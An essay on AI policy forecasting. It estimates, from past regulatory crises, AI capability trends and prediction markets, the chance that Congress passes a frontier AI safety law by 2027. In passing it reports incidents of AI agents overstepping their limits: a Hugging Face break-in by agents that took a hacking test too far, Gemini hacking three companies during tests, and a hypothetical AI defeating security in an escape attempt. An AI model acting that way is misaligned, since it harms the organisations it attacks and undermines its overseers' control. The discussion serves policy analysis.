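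Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting agreements in advance. A draft should settle the main duties and the wording, be divided into parts that governments can match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Governments should also agree on "red lines" that would trigger set responses if crossed, such as reporting a threat, and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. The paper's example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a draft years before countries were willing to adopt it in 2016. That amendment did not follow a sudden crisis, so it shows that a draft saves time once governments agree but not that it helps them agree. Still, drafting takes very little effort compared with improvising in an emergency.

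### Do warning shots change anything?

Some people who worry about AI doubt that even an alarming incident would help much. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, draws this conclusion from the response to COVID-19. Early in 2021 he urged people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It should have been easier to restrict than AI, because a pandemic had just killed millions and only a few researchers, mostly publicly funded, defended it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. By his account the effort achieved almost nothing, and he concluded that governments that fail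 at this will also fail to regulate AI.

Soares considers two replies. One is that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he finds hard to understand. The other is that sensible advisers will be more senior by the next emergency. He has some sympathy with this second reply, but doubts that advisers have much influence.

Readers of the essay objected that COVID-19 is a single case. Governments acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, they noted, and prepared for the Y2K computer bug and began tracking asteroids without waiting for a disaster. The essay's prediction about virus research has also not fully held up. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it at home until new rules were ready, though this was far from a global ban and came five years after the pandemic began.

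A warning shot, by definition, does limited harm, so anyone can dismiss it as a fault that engineers will soon fix. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several earlier ones failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning, but had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that for a warning shot to be convincing, an AI would have to defeat security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain.

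The Hugging Face break-in met part of that standard, but it began as a test of hacking ability, so a sceptic could say that the agents had merely taken the task too far. The response so far has included a voluntary accord but no federal law on frontier developers, so Soares was right to doubt that an incident would quickly produce binding rules. However, an administration that had opposed AI regulation changed its position in 2026, and the bills before Congress became stricter. That is more than the "approximately nothing" that Soares said the pandemic effort had achieved.

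The test is weak, because Congress has had less than five months to act and the administration had begun to shift before the break-in. A forecaster should expect a warning shot to lead to proposals and promises within months, but to a statute only if a suitable bill is already close to passing. This does not refute Soares's larger claim that governments will not do enough. He means international coordination to restrain AI research, and no government has come close to that.

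### Where AI differs from finance

The SEC was 67 years old when Enron failed, so Congress could give it new duties at once. Ramzanali concludes that no federal agency has the legal authority or the resources to regulate AI. A law that creates an agency takes longer to have any effect, because the agency must hire staff before it can write rules. Even Dodd-Frank's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over work and staff from existing agencies, opened a year after the law passed. Until a new AI agency opens, presidents will probably rely on powers meant for other purposes, which they can use and drop quickly. The agency would also depend on AI companies for information and would probably have far less money than they do. Britain started its AI Safety Institute with £100 million over two years, while five American technology companies planned to spend about $700 billion on equipment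 and buildings in 2026.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the major economies needed one another to recover, but with AI, the United States and China each fear that the other will gain from any restraint. Wilkinson and colleagues note that China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models, which makes it hard to verify an agreement. An accident at an American company might even persuade China to keep going while the United States paused. The Soviet Union's rejection of the American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s is a closer precedent than the Basel banking rules.

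Rivalry with China matters less for domestic rules, which don't need other countries' consent, but it affects which ones pass. It favors rules that protect models from theft or limit exports over rules that slow development, whose opponents will cite China whatever kind of crisis has happened.

An AI crisis could cause harm that governments cannot reverse. They can replace a bank's lost capital and close a failing bank over a weekend, and in 1937 officials recovered almost all of the poisonous elixir that had not yet reached patients. But nobody can recall an AI model after thousands of people have copied it, or an engineered virus after it has spread.

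The regulatory cycle also depends on a society surviving each crisis well enough to learn from it. Every case in the historical record meets that condition, because people had to survive the crisis to record it. The cycle can therefore help predict what follows a moderate AI disaster, but not how likely an unrecoverable one is. Anyone who thinks the first large AI accident could be unrecoverable has a strong reason to want rules before a crisis.

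### The arithmetic of delay

The last difference is speed, which can be roughly measured. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses mostly software tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

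Most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If the trend of doubling every 3.6 months held, a 27-hour horizon would double five times in that period, reaching 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The table shows the same calculation for other delays and for a trend half as fast.

| Delay | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7.2 months |
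|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Enron's bankruptcy to Sarbanes-Oxley | 5 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | Start of most duties in the SAFE AI Act | 32 times | 6 times |
| 22 months | Lehman's failure to Dodd-Frank | 69 times | 8 times |
| 40 months | The last two delays, one after the other | About 2,200 times | 47 times |

The bottom row is not a forecast, since few trends of this kind continue unchanged for more than three years. A model that can do tasks 32 times as long also does not become 32 times as dangerous. The measure works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

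Progress could also speed up. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

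Even if AI progressed at half speed, the first models covered by an AI law would be far more capable than those in the incident that prompted it. Financial reform did not face this problem, because company accounts in 2004 looked much like those of 2001. Faster progress probably also means more frequent incidents, so new chances for reform may come sooner than they did in finance.

Speed also changes how rules weaken. A rule that requires a fixed list of tests can weaken without any lobbying if later models have dangerous abilities that the tests don't cover. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Biden's order, could become too broad as ordinary models cross it, or too narrow if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. An agency with the power to update such details would avoid both problems, but a later administration could use the same power to loosen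 the rule without a vote in Congress, as the history of Section 404(b) shows.

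## How can the pattern be turned into a probability?

The record of past crises can give a rough probability for a question with a clear answer and a deadline, such as whether a federal statute with binding safety duties for frontier developers will become law by December 31, 2027. As of December 5, 2026, a calculation from that record gives about 36 percent. Its inputs are illustrative, and slightly different judgements would give anything from 16 to 53 percent.

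### What counts as a yes

A forecaster has to settle the question's wording first. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about 2025, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, required that both chambers pass a bill and that the president sign it or Congress override his veto. The same test works for this forecast. A duty is binding if the government can penalize a developer for ignoring it. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* lists suitable examples, including mandatory risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reporting.

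The law only has to pass by the deadline, so the SAFE AI Act would count despite its 18-month delay in taking effect, but executive orders and voluntary accords would not. A federal copy of California's frontier law would also count, and Congress could pass that more easily than a licensing system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have enacted modest bills that mirror what companies already do, while the most demanding bills have failed.

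### Step 1: a base rate from few cases

The deadline falls 17.5 months after the Hugging Face break-in of mid-July 2026. In the earlier table of time lags, six crises led to a statute, four of them within 17.5 months. Six cases are too few for a reliable raw percentage, so statisticians often start from a prior, which describes what they would believe before seeing any cases. The simplest prior for a proportion, Beta(1,1), treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the average estimate becomes (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

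| Crises counted | Statute within 17.5 months | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The six that led to a statute | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| Those six and the four without one | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| Those ten, FTX and the bank failures of 2023 | 4 of 12 | 36% |
| Those twelve and ten forgotten crises that changed nothing | 4 of 22 | 21% |

The top row is the wrong one to use for a forecast made in July 2026, because nobody knew then whether the break-in would lead to a statute. The number of forgotten crises, ten, is made up to account for those missing from the case studies. Adding quick successes such as the thalidomide and Uvalde laws would also raise the estimate. Even with the list fixed at ten cases, a 90 percent interval runs from 20 to 65 percent.

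A different reference class leaves out crises and treats each of the four years since ChatGPT's release as a trial. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted AI law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it puts no safety duties on frontier developers. Congress has therefore passed no frontier statute in those four years, and the same formula gives 1 in 6, or 17 percent, for the next year. That estimate is sensible for someone who thinks the events of 2026 changed nothing.

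### Step 2: a hazard rate, including unfinished cases

Unlike the base rate, a hazard rate accounts for the time that has already passed. The simplest estimate of it divides the number of laws by the total number of months in which a law could have passed.

The six crises that led to laws did so after 1.5, 8, 8, 17, 22 and 22 months, a total of 78.5 months. Six laws in 78.5 months is a rate of 7.6 percent a month. At that rate, the chance of a law in the 13 months left before the deadline would be 1 − exp(−0.076 × 13), or 63 percent.

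That is too high because it leaves out the crises that never produced a law. Statisticians call a case censored when observation stops before the event happens, and a censored case still adds its months of waiting to the total. If the forecaster follows each crisis for at most 24 months, the four crises without a law add 96 months, and the rate drops to 6 / 174.5, or 3.4 percent a month. The AI case is also censored, with less than five months of waiting so far. Adding it hardly changes the rate, and the chance of a law in the next 13 months is then 35 percent.

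The estimate depends heavily on the choice to stop counting at 24 months. Following the four failures to December 2026 would add more than 1,500 months, mostly from the ginger extract poisonings of 1930, and lower the chance to about 5 percent. That figure would be absurdly low for a five-month-old crisis. Congress passed laws at a rate of about 3 percent a month in the first year after these crises and about 4 percent in the second, and passed none after that. The rate is therefore roughly steady for the first two years, and the deadline falls within them.

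The lack of a law so far is also only weak evidence that none will come. Five of the six crises that led to a law still had none after five months. If 60 percent of crises eventually lead to a law, five months without one should lower the probability only to 56 percent.

### Step 3: adjusting for the politics of 2027

A forecast is easier to adjust in odds than in percentages. A probability of 35 percent is odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely when a law is coming as when one isn't, it multiplies the odds by two. All the multipliers used here are judgements.

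| Consideration | Multiply odds by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point from the hazard rate | – | 35% |
| The break-in did much less harm than most past crises | 0.6 | 24% |
| Democrats control Congress and treat AI as a priority | 2.5 | 45% |
| A Republican president has to sign | 0.6 | 33% |
| The parties disagree about pre-emption | 0.8 | 28% |
| *If no much worse incident follows* | 0.9 | 26% |
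| *If a much worse incident follows* | 4, instead of 0.9 | 61% |

If the chance of a much worse incident in time to matter is 30 percent, the estimate is 0.7 × 26 + 0.3 × 61, or about 36 percent.

It is easy to count one fact several times in a table like this. The Democratic victory, the stricter draft bills and the defeats of industry-backed candidates all partly reflect public unease about AI, so they share one multiplier. The same multiplier covers an NBC exit poll, cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. But he infers this largely from the election results, so raising the estimate again because of his forecast would count those results twice.

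The multiplier for Congress could be larger if Democrats agreed. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect them to fracture because many different kinds of Democrat won. But Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to act. Her standing seems to have risen. The Institute for Law & AI noted that in June neither she nor Obernolte appeared to have the backing of party leaders, but by September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was pointing to her work as an example of what the party was doing. 2027 is also a favourable time to legislate. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advises people who want AI legislation to pass it after the midterms and before the next primaries.

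A law would be hard to pass without Trump's signature. On the day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Ending debate in the Senate would then take four Republicans, while overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He has since signed the accord, and Hashim thinks the defeat could make him willing to sign a law. A multiplier of 0.6 reflects the assumption that he is an obstacle to a law but could be persuaded to sign one.

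The 0.8 for pre-emption covers only the remaining risk that Republicans insist on overriding state laws while Democrats such as Senator Maria Cantwell refuse to accept that in exchange for a weak federal standard. Pre-emption blocked oil spill legislation for fourteen years, which might suggest a lower number, but the new majorities have already made the dispute less important, and the multiplier for Congress includes that effect.

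Another minor incident is close to certain, so it shouldn't change the estimate much. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May, and that researchers are examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. An incident would count as much worse than these only if it killed people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The historical rate already includes some repeated shocks, such as WorldCom's collapse after Enron's, so the estimate has to fall slightly if no much worse incident happens, hence the 0.9.

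The 16 percent figure comes from multipliers of 1.5 for Congress and 0.4 for the president, and a 15 percent chance of a much worse incident. The 53 percent figure uses multipliers of 3.5 and 0.8, and a 40 percent chance of such an incident. Reasonable people could hold either set of views.

### What markets and forecasters expected

No live question on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket appears to match this one, and no expert survey seems to cover it. The closest questions have different deadlines or measure different things. The estimates quoted here all predate the election.

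In mid-2026, the largest crowd, 820 forecasters, gave a 21 percent probability on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which counts executive orders and has a deadline at the end of 2026. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) has the right deadline, but a veto over releases is only one possible duty. Its estimate was 10 percent in June 2025, from 18 forecasters, and about 30 percent a year later.

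Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* comes closest in substance, since it counts only laws that require safety evaluations or licensing. In December 2025 its prices implied a 64 percent chance that such a law would be in force before 2028, 69 percent before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030. The chance can't fall as the deadline gets later, and only four people had traded, with play money, so these prices deserve almost no weight.

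Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money on AI legislation, though not much. On June 3, 2026, Kalshi's contract on an AI law by the end of the year stood at 17 percent, with $31 traded in the previous day, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Polymarket's similar contract stood at 9 percent; Orrery had recorded it at around 26 to 28 percent a few weeks earlier. Both contracts would also have paid out for narrow limits on how companies use AI.

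These prices can still be a check. If traders expected the same chance every month, 9 percent over the seven months to January implies 16 percent over the next 13 months, and 17 percent implies 29 percent. Traders set those prices before the break-in and the Democratic victory, so an estimate of 36 percent six months later is at least not far out of line with them.

### How well do people forecast by analogy?

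The whole calculation relies on analogies, and the evidence on unaided analogies is discouraging. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, and neither group did much better than guessing.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a stricter procedure. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the current one, and match each past outcome to one of the outcomes possible now. An administrator derives the forecast from these answers, so the experts cannot overrule them. Across eight conflicts, 32 percent of unaided expert forecasts were right, compared with 46 percent of those from structured analogies. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.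 Collaboration among experts did not improve accuracy.

Applied here, with illustrative similarity scores out of ten, the procedure might look like this:

| Analogy | Similarity | Main reason | Law within 17.5 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 6 | Democratic Congress, Republican president, pre-emption dispute | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 5 | Trump signed, after repeated accidents | No, about four months too late |
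| FTX, 2022 | 5 | Young industry with heavy election spending | No |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 4 | New product and a bill already waiting | Yes |
| East Palestine, 2023 | 4 | Bipartisan bill, limited harm | No |
| Enron, 2001 | 3 | Republican president, but an old regulator | Yes |

The cases with a timely law have 13 of the 27 points, or 48 percent. A slightly faster aircraft law would have raised that to 67 percent, so the method is fragile. It also has the same bias toward famous crises as the base rate, which is a reason to stay nearer 36 percent. Green and Armstrong's results support writing the comparisons down before reaching a conclusion. They provide little evidence about accuracy on this question, because the experts in that research chose between a few possible decisions in a conflict rather than predicting when a legislature would act.

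### How long would the law keep its force?

The standard formula for survival is S(t) = exp(−λt), where S(t) is the chance that a law has not been materially weakened after *t* years and λ is its yearly hazard rate. Here, a law counts as materially weakened if Congress repeals it, if a main duty starts more than a year late, or if exemptions remove more than a quarter of the developers it first covered.

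Federal programmes had a 4 to 5 percent chance a year of ending or changing substantially in their first decade, which implies about 20 percent over five years. Laws passed after crises have been weakened more often. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank each lost something important within five years, while the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and most of the 2020 aircraft law did not. Those two cases out of five give an estimate of 43 percent with the same prior as before, or 57 percent if the deadline Congress lifted for Boeing also counts as weakening. A yearly hazard λ of 0.12 gives S(5) = 0.55, so the chance of material weakening within five years would be about 45 percent.

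A constant λ is convenient but doubtful. Ragusa and Birkhead found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then falls, and the rules for chemical plants and offshore drilling changed mainly when the presidency changed hands. A more realistic calculation would let the rate depend on the president. Suppose Trump signs the law in October 2027 and the rate is 0.10 until January 2029, then 0.05 under a president who supports the law or 0.20 under one who opposes it.

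The chance of weakening by October 2032 is then 27 percent if the supporter wins and 58 percent if the opponent wins. If the two are equally likely to win, the average is 43 percent, almost the same as with a constant rate. But a forecaster should expect to revise this estimate sharply after the November 2028 election.

Multiplying the two results gives 0.36 × 0.55, or about a 20 percent chance that a law passes by the end of 2027 and keeps its main force for five years. The two probabilities aren't fully independent, because a bill mild enough for Trump to sign would probably give later opponents less reason to attack it.

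### Signals that should change the estimate

| Signal | Illustrative new estimate |
|---|---|
| Trump says he will sign a particular bill with binding duties | 65% |
| Trump threatens to veto any such bill | 20% |
| At least four Republican senators sponsor one | 50% |
| Committees in both chambers approve one by June 30, 2027 | 55% |
| They have not done so by then | 17% |
| An AI incident kills people or does more than $1 billion in damage | 60% |
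| Democrats still back rival bills in September 2027 | 15% |
| Leaders put binding duties into the final text of the annual defence bill | 75% |

The defence bill deserves special attention because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, usually in December. It has occasionally become law in the first days of January, which would be too late for this forecast. New bills, hearings and open letters should barely change the estimate, which already accounts for many of them.

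Today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If committee approval by the end of June has a 50 percent chance, and the estimate would be 55 percent with approval and 17 percent without it, today's estimate should be 36 percent. A forecaster who would raise the estimate on approval but leave it unchanged otherwise has set it too low. The estimate should also fall as time passes without a law. At a steady rate, a 36 percent chance over 13 months shrinks to about 19 percent with six months left. The decline should probably be somewhat slower, because Congress often passes legislation at the end of the year.

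### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 36 percent would score (0.36 − 1)², or 0.41, if the law passes, and 0.36², or 0.13, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. Some forecasting sites add up the scores for both outcomes, which doubles all these numbers.

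Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes 36 percent and reports it has an expected score of 0.23. Reporting 10 percent to look decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

One result can't show whether the method works, because a forecast of 36 percent is compatible with either outcome. A forecaster should also record estimates for related questions, such as whether a Senate committee approves a bill, whether the final text overrides state laws and whether the first duties start on time. The answers will be correlated, since one veto could settle several of them, so a fair test needs questions from other industries and countries. If the adjustments for politics don't give a better average score over a few dozen questions than using the base rate every time, the forecaster should drop them.
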